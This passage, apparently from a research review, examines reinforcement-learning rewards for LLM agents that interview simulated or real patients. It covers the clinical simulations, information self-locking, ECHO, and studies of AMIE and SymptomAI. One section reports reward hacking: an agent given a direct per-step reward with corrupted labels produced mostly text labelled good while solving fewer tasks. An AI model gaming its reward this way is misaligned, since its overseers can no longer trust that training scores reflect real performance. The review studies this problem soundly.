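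In the last column, patients at high risk of a clot did best with the agent that asked least. Murphy and Saenz attribute a similar result at λ = 0 to an aggressive policy that treats on little evidence, which suits patients who need treatment but could endanger those likely to bleed. Scoring one vulnerable group separately can therefore mislead as badly as an average if the group with the opposite risk isn't scored too.

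### Starting from a careful agent

Developers usually train a model on example interviews before reinforcement learning. For the refill task, Murphy and Saenz first trained the model on 800 interviews that showed a careful procedure, such as checking kidney function before renewing a blood-pressure drug.

| Agent | Average score | High-risk score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
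| After example interviews | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Then outcome reward only | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Then with information reward (λ = 0.2) | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

Training with either reward removed the model's initial caution. The high-risk score ended far below the untrained model's, while the average score rose to its highest level. At an early checkpoint, the high-risk score was still 0.205 with the information reward, compared with −0.007 for outcome-only training, but further training eliminated the difference.

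The agent's shorter questioning, which the researchers credit for the higher average, explains only part of the increase. Dropping from 2.8 questions to 1.3 accounts for 0.045 of the 0.113 rise, and the rest came from actions that suited the average patient better. The agent handled common cases better but had become worse at recognising exceptions. Only seven of the 60 patients were high-risk, too few for their losses to outweigh the gains on everyone else.

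The same λ of 0.2 thus left an agent asking too few questions in the refill task and made one ask too many in the dosing task. A designer can't reuse the weight from one clinical task in another, even when the penalty per question is identical.

### Repairing a gap in the examples

Example interviews can also leave out the dangerous cases. When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk patient from the examples for acute diagnosis, the model never chose emergency treatment in testing. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen an action the agent never tries. They then kept 30% of the high-risk examples, and emergency treatment appeared in 21% of sampled interviews. They tried to repair that model with further training. This test used 200 patients, 14 of them high-risk.

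| Agent | Average score | High-risk score | High-risk cases matched | Benign cases matched | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased examples | 0.337 | −0.285 | 100% | 92% | 3.0 |
| Then with information reward | 0.236 | 0.092 | 14% | 45% | 2.2 |
| Then asking and committing separately | 0.292 | 0.040 | 36% | 16% | 4.3 |

In the first row, the agent can score terribly on high-risk patients and still match every case because a case counts as matched if any one of 12 interviews succeeds. An agent that succeeds in 20% of interviews would match a case 93% of the time, since 1 − 0.8¹² = 0.93. A perfect share therefore shows that the agent is capable of the right procedure, but it may still fail in the one interview a patient gets.

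The researchers conclude that neither method closed the gap. Both considerably improved the score, which is closer to what a patient would experience, and the average high-risk interview went from harmful to slightly useful. But both methods made care worse for everyone else, and neither came close to the best policy. The experiment had no agent trained on the outcome alone, so it can't show which of the two rewards is better at closing the gap.

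All of these simulations simplify medicine heavily. Findings are either present or absent, and patients always answer truthfully. No clinician has checked the table of harms. Each result comes from a single training run, except for the comparison of the outcome and information rewards in acute diagnosis. The hidden variable in acute diagnosis is the severity of the illness, which makes the task about as favourable to an entropy reward as a clinical task can be.

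### Why outcome-trained agents stop learning from answers

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the failure to learn. An agent needs to ask informative questions and use the answers, and learning either skill depends on the other. If the agent misreads the answer to a good question, it makes the wrong decision, and the outcome reward gives the question no credit. If it asks poor questions, it gets no practice at using good answers. The paper calls this trap information self-locking.

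To test this, they kept the questions an agent had asked but had a stronger model or a hand-written rule interpret the answers. The reward then correlated much more strongly with how informative the questions were. The agent had already been asking good questions, but its poor use of the answers had obscured the value of those questions during training.

They also give a mathematical version. For an agent that is weak at both skills, and under several technical assumptions, one training update is limited by approximately

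improvement in questions ≤ η × α × (skill at using answers)

improvement in using answers ≤ η × (β₁ × quality of questions + β₂ × skill at using answers)

where η is the size of the update and the other letters are constants of the task. An agent that gets nothing from answers therefore has no push towards better questions. The result implies slow escape from the trap and doesn't prove that an agent stays there for good.

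The clearest medical evidence comes from MediQ, a benchmark in which the agent questions a simulated patient and then chooses an answer from a list. The researchers replaced all the patient's replies with "Unknown" and measured how far accuracy fell.

| Agent | Real replies | "Unknown" replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25% | 30.50% | 10.75 points |
| After outcome-only training | 61.00% | 55.50% | 5.50 points |

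The trained agent did better with no information from the patient than the untrained one did with a full interview. It had mostly learned to answer from the opening description. This has some value, since a doctor also learns a lot from the first complaint, but the 20-point rise in accuracy came with less reliance on the interview. The agent also stuck to its initial judgement more often.

### Moving credit instead of adding reward

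Zou and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the outcome reward unchanged. A simple check labels each question +1 if the reply revealed something new and −1 if it didn't, and a similar label records whether the agent's confidence moved towards the truth. During the update, the method shifts credit from the steps marked −1 to those marked +1 in the same interview. If three questions are informative and one isn't, each informative question gains λ/3 and the uninformative one loses λ. These adjustments always add up to zero, so the agent can't collect more from them in total by asking more questions, whereas it can with an ordinary information reward.

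The table gives success rates on MediQ and on a harder set of troubleshooting conversations, for agents based on the language models Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | MediQ, Qwen | MediQ, Llama | Troubleshooting, Qwen | Troubleshooting, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 17.3% |
| Outcome reward only | 50.5% | 63.5% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Credit shifted between questions | 57.3% | 71.8% | 36.0% | 42.0% |
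| Also for use of answers | 61.3% | 70.8% | 42.3% | 49.0% |

(The outcome-only Qwen agent scores 50.5% here and 61% in the test with "Unknown" replies, so the two results may come from different runs.)

The improvement in the questions themselves is harder to judge. On MediQ, the measure that also supplied the training labels rose from 0.222 to 0.539, while GPT-5's rubric score for the questions rose only from 0.275 to 0.335. The scales differ, but the agent seems to have improved most on the measure it trained on. GPT-5's score for how the agent used the answers rose much more, from 0.355 to 0.666.

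Zou and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach, rewarding the agent directly for every step with a good label. They compared the two approaches on a task where the agent infers a user's preferences, and deliberately corrupted some of the labels.

| Labels | Direct reward | Shifted credit |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 73.7% | 80.3% |
| 20% reversed at random | 32.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% reversed at random | 18.3% | 30.3% |
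| 30% of −1 labels changed to +1 | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| 50% of −1 labels changed to +1 | 17.3% | 26.0% |

A direct reward with uncorrupted labels quadrupled the 18.3% success rate of outcome-only training. When the researchers changed half of the bad labels to good ones, the direct reward did slightly worse than outcome-only training, even though the agent produced over seven times as much text labeled good as text labeled bad. This is reward hacking in a question-asking agent, although the researchers introduced the label errors deliberately.

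The exact figures are somewhat suspect. Reversing half the labels at random leaves them with no information, so the researchers' own theory predicts no benefit from shifting credit, yet shifting credit beat outcome-only training by 12 points. Shifted credit also scored higher with a fifth of the labels reversed (65.0%) than with a tenth reversed (40.0%). Chance evidently changes these results by ten points or more, so the large gap at 20% reversal is suggestive, but the small gaps are weak evidence.

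### Crediting each question against an exact belief

Nath and colleagues remove the uncertainty about labels. In their number game, the agent has ten turns to find a secret number by asking about properties such as its range or whether it is even. Every number consistent with the answers so far is equally likely, so the exact belief is the list of remaining candidates. Their method, ECHO, rewards each question mainly for the fraction of candidates it eliminates, and compares it with questions asked at the same turn in parallel attempts.

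The comparison agent trained with GRPO on the same rewards, summed over the whole game. Since both agents had an information reward, the experiment tests how credit is assigned, not whether an information reward helps.

| Agent | Games solved | Questions that eliminated nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.0% | 38.6% |
| Rewards added up over the game | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| ECHO | 45.3% | 18.6% |
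| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without special training | 43.1% | 25.4% |

The success rate tripled with the same rewards, and this result held across three runs. The agent learned something close to binary search, with 61% of its clues concerning the range of the number. It also recovered better from wasted questions, solving 32% of the games in which it asked at least one, compared with 9% for the other agent.

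The fraction of candidates eliminated is a suitable reward for comparing attempts turn by turn. Under a plain information reward, an attempt that starts well has less left to gain and can look worse later. With the fractional reward, halving the list earns 0.5 whether 100 candidates remain or 10. But adding up the fractions favors slower questioning. Going from 100 candidates to 25 in one question earns 0.75, while going from 100 to 50 and then to 25 earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. Information gain would count both as 2 bits. The agent trained on totals therefore had an incentive to go slowly, although bonuses for finishing early worked against it.

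Nath and colleagues also prove that some tasks require an agent to use the answers it receives. In their example, each answer reveals which question to ask next. An agent that uses the answers always succeeds, while one that ignores them succeeds at most 2^(1−d) of the time over d steps, or 0.2% for ten steps. This proves that the agent has to use its belief, but not that only an information reward can teach it to, because the outcome reward favours the same behaviour.

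The game leaves out much of what makes an interview difficult. The prompt lists the remaining candidates at every turn, so the agent never has to work out what the answers imply, the skill that Zou and colleagues found to be the bottleneck. The agent also doesn't have to commit to a candidate, because the game ends as soon as only one is left.

Even in such a game, "best" can mean different things. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) computes the policy that identifies a target in the fewest questions on average. The paper distinguishes this from choosing the question with the largest immediate fall in entropy, which looks only one question ahead. The best policy in the clinical simulations differs from both, since it may stop with several conditions still possible if they call for the same action.

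### Rewarding the decision to stop

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact belief to teach the agent when to commit to an answer. In one of its visual puzzles, an object is under one of four cups and the agent has lifted two. It could now lift a third cup or guess. An outcome reward gives a lucky guess full credit. The paper's reward instead compares the agent's choice with that of a program that knows the exact probabilities and looks ahead. Lifting another cup scores about 0 and guessing scores about −7.4, whether or not the guess is right.

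Three models that can read images were trained, and each was tested on three sets of puzzles. Performance improved in all nine combinations of model and puzzle set, by 17.1% on average, while agents trained on the outcome alone scored below the untrained models on average. The share of answers given too early fell from 76–87% to 44–46%.

After training, the agents gathered evidence for longer before answering, but they did not search any better. Each step brought in about as much evidence as before, and their answers were no more accurate when given the same evidence. Before training, the models often wrote that several answers were still possible and then guessed anyway, at between 3% and 68% of the turns where this could happen. After training, they did so at no more than 2.2%. A reward based only on the information each question reveals wouldn't directly target this fault, because the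 agents were ignoring uncertainty they had already stated.

### Do the studies agree?

The results for outcome-only training are largely consistent. It reduced the number of questions in the clinical simulations, left the questions no more informative in Zou and colleagues' work, and did not stop early guessing in the puzzles. The models and tasks differed, however, and in the simulations the outcome reward was exactly the true goal. The number game can't confirm the pattern because neither trained agent was rewarded for the outcome alone.

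However, an agent can ask fewer questions for good reasons. In *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026), training with GRPO cut an agent's queries by 4.65 per case while its score for gathering information rose by 0.63 on a scale of 0 to 5. Another training method, GDPO, added 2.22 queries and raised the score by 0.83. The reward included a rubric that favoured facts relevant to the decision and penalised redundant ones. The agents trained partly on this score, so its rise isn't independent evidence of better plans.

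The studies agree less about the remedy. Murphy and Saenz call their method "credit-assignment GRPO", but it adds the information credit to the interview's total reward, so every question in the interview gets the same advantage. Nath and colleagues trained their losing agent the same way. The modest gains in acute diagnosis may therefore understate what question-level credit could achieve. But the information credit came from a perfect simulator. With real patients, a program would have to estimate which questions were informative, and a direct reward can fail quickly when those estimates are wrong, as it did with the corrupted labels.

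Some mistakes were worse than others only in the clinical simulations, where no reward brought an agent close to the best policy for high-risk patients. These experiments don't show whether the agents were rewarded for the wrong thing or the credit went to the wrong questions. Murphy and Saenz suggest rewarding reductions in expected regret instead of entropy, and their simulator already contains everything needed to do so. Giving that reward after each question, with enough high-risk patients to measure the effect, would separate the two explanations.

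## Do good scores with simulated patients show usefulness in the clinic?

A good score with simulated patients is weak evidence that an agent would help real ones. The score can predict usefulness in the clinic only if the case file contains the facts that matter, the simulated patient answers much as a real one would, and the score reflects the care that follows. Researchers have found problems with each of these conditions. They have also tested conversational systems with thousands of real people, but the systems in the main studies followed written instructions for interviewing and had not learned to interview from rewards.

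### Questions the case file can't answer

Authors usually write up a case once they know the diagnosis, and they include what turned out to matter. A doctor might sensibly ask a patient with chest pain about recent long flights, which raise the risk of a blood clot in the lung. If the patient turned out to have had a heart attack, the file may not mention travel, and a reward like *ProMed*'s would then give the question no credit. Over many cases, an agent could learn to ask about what authors record instead of what a doctor needs to rule out.

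*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduces SDBench, a benchmark that turns 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interviews in which the agent can ask questions and order tests. If the agent orders a test that the original case doesn't describe, a "Gatekeeper" model makes up a plausible result. The agent therefore can't use missing results to infer which tests the case's author thought relevant, but it then reasons from a result that didn't come from a real patient.

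Records from ordinary care can also mislead. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's conversational system AMIE at a Boston clinic. Two patients had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related or mental health problem, which the study excluded. In both cases, the clinic had recorded a different reason for the visit. A simulated patient built from those records would have given the wrong reason for the visit.

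### Are simulated patients too helpful?

The most common faults of simulated patients are oversharing and too little variety, according to *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026). Direct comparisons with real patients are scarce. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) uses conversations with human actors as its standard, because privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain.

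The most detailed comparison of simulated users with people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks and gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The same agent served both groups.

| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages (GPT-4o as the user) | 1.0% | 29.0% |
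| Polite messages (GPT-4o) | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty (GPT-4o) | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Tasks the agent completed | up to 77.8% | 63.6% |

The simulated users tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while people gave less information and complained more when something went wrong. Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent look more successful than it was with people. A prompt based on these findings made one simulator more human in some respects, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The researchers warn that the results may not extend to clinical conversations. The human customers in the study were also role-playing.

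*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) made simulated patients harder to interview. The patients could forget dates, ramble, misunderstand medical words, panic, hide embarrassing facts or insist on a diagnosis they had read about online. A second program checked each reply against the medical record so that a confused patient wouldn't invent symptoms. When patients had two of these problems at once, the diagnostic accuracy of seven language models fell by 15 to 25 percentage points, and interviews grew 34% to 55% longer. The researchers chose how severe the problems were, so these figures show how fragile the models are but don't measure how much accuracy they would lose in a real clinic.

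Unreliable answers also change how much information a question provides. In the earlier example with two equally likely diseases, asking about fever gained 0.278 bits. If patients give the wrong answer one time in five, a yes should move the belief only to 68/32 instead of 80/20, and the gain drops to 0.096 bits. With λ at 0.2, the reward for the question is now 0.019, less than its penalty of 0.03. An agent that had learned from truthful patients would still move to 80/20 and be overconfident.

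Repeating a question also becomes useful when patients' answers can be wrong. It earns no reward with the truthful patients of Murphy and Saenz, but if each answer has an independent one-in-five chance of being wrong, asking about fever a second time gains another 0.05 bits. *VeriSim* includes patients who deny drinking alcohol and admit it only after sympathetic follow-up questions. AMIE summarises what it has understood and invites corrections before giving its assessment. An information reward would discourage this step if the simulated patient never made mistakes.

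### Patients with every symptom

Simulated patients can also be too typical. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 language models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients and compared their answers with those of real respondents who had the same total scores. The real respondents' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times more. On a standard depression questionnaire, real people with fairly high scores answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the items, while the models did so for at most 4.5%. People told to fake an injury gave more realistic patterns of post-traumatic symptoms than any of the models did.

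This matters for an agent that has to learn which symptoms a patient lacks. When researchers told simulated patients only how severe their depression was, the patients nearly always appeared to have all eight of the symptoms checked. An agent that reported every symptom regardless of the patient's answers would have done as well as a careful one. The researchers then gave the simulated patients symptom profiles from real people, who lacked 18.8% of the symptoms. The assessment agent matched these profiles on 96–98% of symptoms, compared with 81% for an agent that reported every symptom.

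Most of the medical agents in earlier sections trained with simulated patients that had a full case file, so they probably avoided the worst of this. But real profiles restored only half to two thirds of the natural variation in the interviews, because the models tended to exaggerate mild symptoms.

There is some evidence in favour of simulated patients. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) compared several simulators with three physicians who played patients, and GPT-4o came closest to the physicians on all four measures. Replacing GPT-4o with another model made little difference to how the tested agents' accuracy developed during the conversation. This result, like *ProMed*'s tests with different simulators, is reassuring about comparisons between agents. However, a physician playing a patient knows which details a doctor needs, and two simulators can give similar results because they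 are unrealistic in the same way.

### What do the benchmarks score?

Many interactive benchmarks mainly score the final diagnosis. In AgentClinic, the agent questions simulated patients and uses clinical tools before making a diagnosis. MediQ also scores only the final answer, so a good score doesn't require good questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that a 30-billion-parameter model could answer about 60–70% of the cases correctly from the opening information alone.

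SDBench also measures the cost of the questions and tests. Its developers' system, MAI-DxO, imitates a panel of doctors with different roles, and it raised accuracy while lowering the cost of testing. A score that includes cost would penalise an agent for ordering an unnecessary endoscopy, which the reward used by Li, Shung and Stadie barely does. But cost is only part of the burden, since a cheap test can still be painful or frightening.

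*ResidencyRL* scores more of the consultation, including the treatment plan, communication and missed warning signs. One of its simulated patients, Wendi, has swollen lips and says she takes "a blood pressure pill", but names it only if the agent asks. The name matters because some blood pressure drugs can cause this swelling. With difficult patients, training raised the share of cases with a good diagnosis from 81% to 88% and reduced missed warning signs by 31%. Clinicians who didn't know which agent was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 comparisons. But the consultations were all simulated, so these results don't measure whether real patients recovered.

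Huang and colleagues measure the questioning separately from the final answer. Their benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, contains 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In most of them, the researchers know which facts are missing, so they can check whether the agent had collected enough information to determine the answer before giving one. They call this final sufficiency. They also test each problem with several correct answers, so an agent cannot succeed by always guessing the most likely one.

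The models nearly always detected that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, their estimates were too low about four times as often as too high. Telling them the right number helped only slightly, because they still had trouble picking the right facts. They also often stopped asking questions too early. A poor first question did little harm if the second was useful. For 12 of 14 models, it changed the share of problems on which they collected enough information by at most five percentage points. Continuing to ask questions mattered more as the number of missing facts grew.

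The medical problems come from decision trees in guidelines and textbooks, where the order of questions can matter. For example, a doctor needs to know whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic before choosing an examination. The models were less accurate when they asked in the wrong order, even if they collected every necessary fact. An information reward based only on the final belief would not penalize the wrong order, because the same answers give the same total in any order.

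In games of twenty questions, models whose questions had higher expected information gain generally did better, but some models that asked similarly informative questions had very different success rates. When the researchers gave several models the same finished conversation, the stronger ones identified the answer more often. Zou and colleagues likewise found that using the answers is a separate skill.

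Final sufficiency also has a weakness as a medical measure, because it depends on what the agent has to determine. In the A/B/C example, an agent that has to name the condition needs both Question 1 and Question 2. If it only has to choose between sending the patient home and giving emergency treatment, Question 2 is enough. MT-InfoSeek's medical targets include both diagnoses and treatment decisions, but it treats all questions as equally burdensome and all wrong answers as equally bad.

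### What happened with real people?

Language models can lose much of their accuracy when members of the public describe a case to them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bean and colleagues in which accuracy was 94.9% when a model read the medical scenarios directly and 34.5% when members of the public relayed them in conversation. Breda and colleagues attribute the drop largely to incomplete or inaccurate descriptions. But the participants were describing scenarios they had been given, and people may describe their own symptoms better.

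Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms to one of five agents based on Google's Gemini. One agent let the user lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user first. The interviewing agents averaged 27.57% higher accuracy than the user-led agent, where an agent was counted as accurate if the correct diagnosis was among its top five. This is good evidence that asking real people more questions improves diagnostic accuracy.

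It is less clear that choosing the questions cleverly helps. Two of the interviewing agents followed the standard topics that medical schools teach and were right 77.5% of the time. The two that chose their own questions were right 72.1% of the time, and the difference could easily be due to chance. None of these agents had been trained to choose informative questions, so an agent trained with an information reward might still do better than one that follows the standard list. Any trial of such a reward should include the list as a comparison.

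The accuracy figures depend on self-reported diagnoses, which only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants provided. The study also didn't measure whether using the agent improved anyone's health.

In a clinical study of AMIE, a hundred adults talked to it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and their doctors received the conversation and a summary. Eight weeks later, reviewers took the final diagnosis from the medical records of the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included it in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Independent physicians rated AMIE's treatment plans about as appropriate and safe as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective, a difference that a score for diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure.

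The 90% figure may be somewhat high. The doctors could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis, and no test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better because of AMIE.

Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. This is encouraging, but if 3% of conversations had a problem serious enough to stop them, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 conversations. Clinic staff had already judged that none of these patients needed emergency care, so the study provides little evidence about missed heart attacks.

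Brodeur and colleagues extracted the probabilities that AMIE gave to each diagnosis during the conversation. AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether its final list of diagnoses was right or wrong. A reward for reducing that uncertainty would therefore have been about as large for the failed interviews as for the successful ones.

### Has anyone tested an information reward with real patients?

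No known trial shows that training an agent with an information reward improves care. Researchers appear to have tested only one such agent, DoctorAgent-RL, on real patients. Feng and colleagues rewarded it for each answered question, and *ResidencyRL* describes it as having validated "proactive questioning with real patients". Even a good result would not show whether the reward helped, because there was no version trained without it for comparison.

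The other studies don't fill this gap. AMIE and the *SymptomAI* agents were general models with instructions and no information reward. *ResidencyRL* says that its agent still needs testing with real patients. *Doctor-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to question patients and had two physicians judge its conversations, but it calls the system unsuitable for direct clinical use.

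### A trial that could show a benefit

A trial would need to separate the effect of the information reward from the effect of using an agent. Researchers could randomly assign patients to usual care, an agent trained only on outcomes, or the same agent trained with an added information reward. Comparing the two agents would show what the reward contributes, and comparing each with usual care would show whether patients benefit from the agent. A fourth group could use an agent that asks the standard list of questions.

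The main outcome should matter to patients, such as whether they received the right care in time. The researchers should also record missed emergencies, unnecessary tests, interview length, distress, and whether patients followed the advice. They should analyze everyone they assigned to a group, including people who quit partway through, because an agent that asks too much may drive away the sickest patients. The people who decide the final diagnosis shouldn't know which group a patient was in, and follow-up should be the same for every group. Medical records would be more reliable for follow-up than asking participants to report back, since few did so in the Fitbit study.

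Such a trial is feasible in principle. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces one with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, although the study covers conversational AI in general, not information rewards.

Missed emergencies would be the hardest result to measure, because they are rare. Suppose one agent misses 10% of emergencies and the other misses 5%. The trial would need about 430 emergencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 2% of patients have an emergency, as in the A/B/C example, that means more than 21,000 patients per group. In a hospital department where 20% of patients have one, about 2,200 per group would be enough. However, a physician would have to supervise the interviews closely, and the agent could not be allowed to delay treatment.
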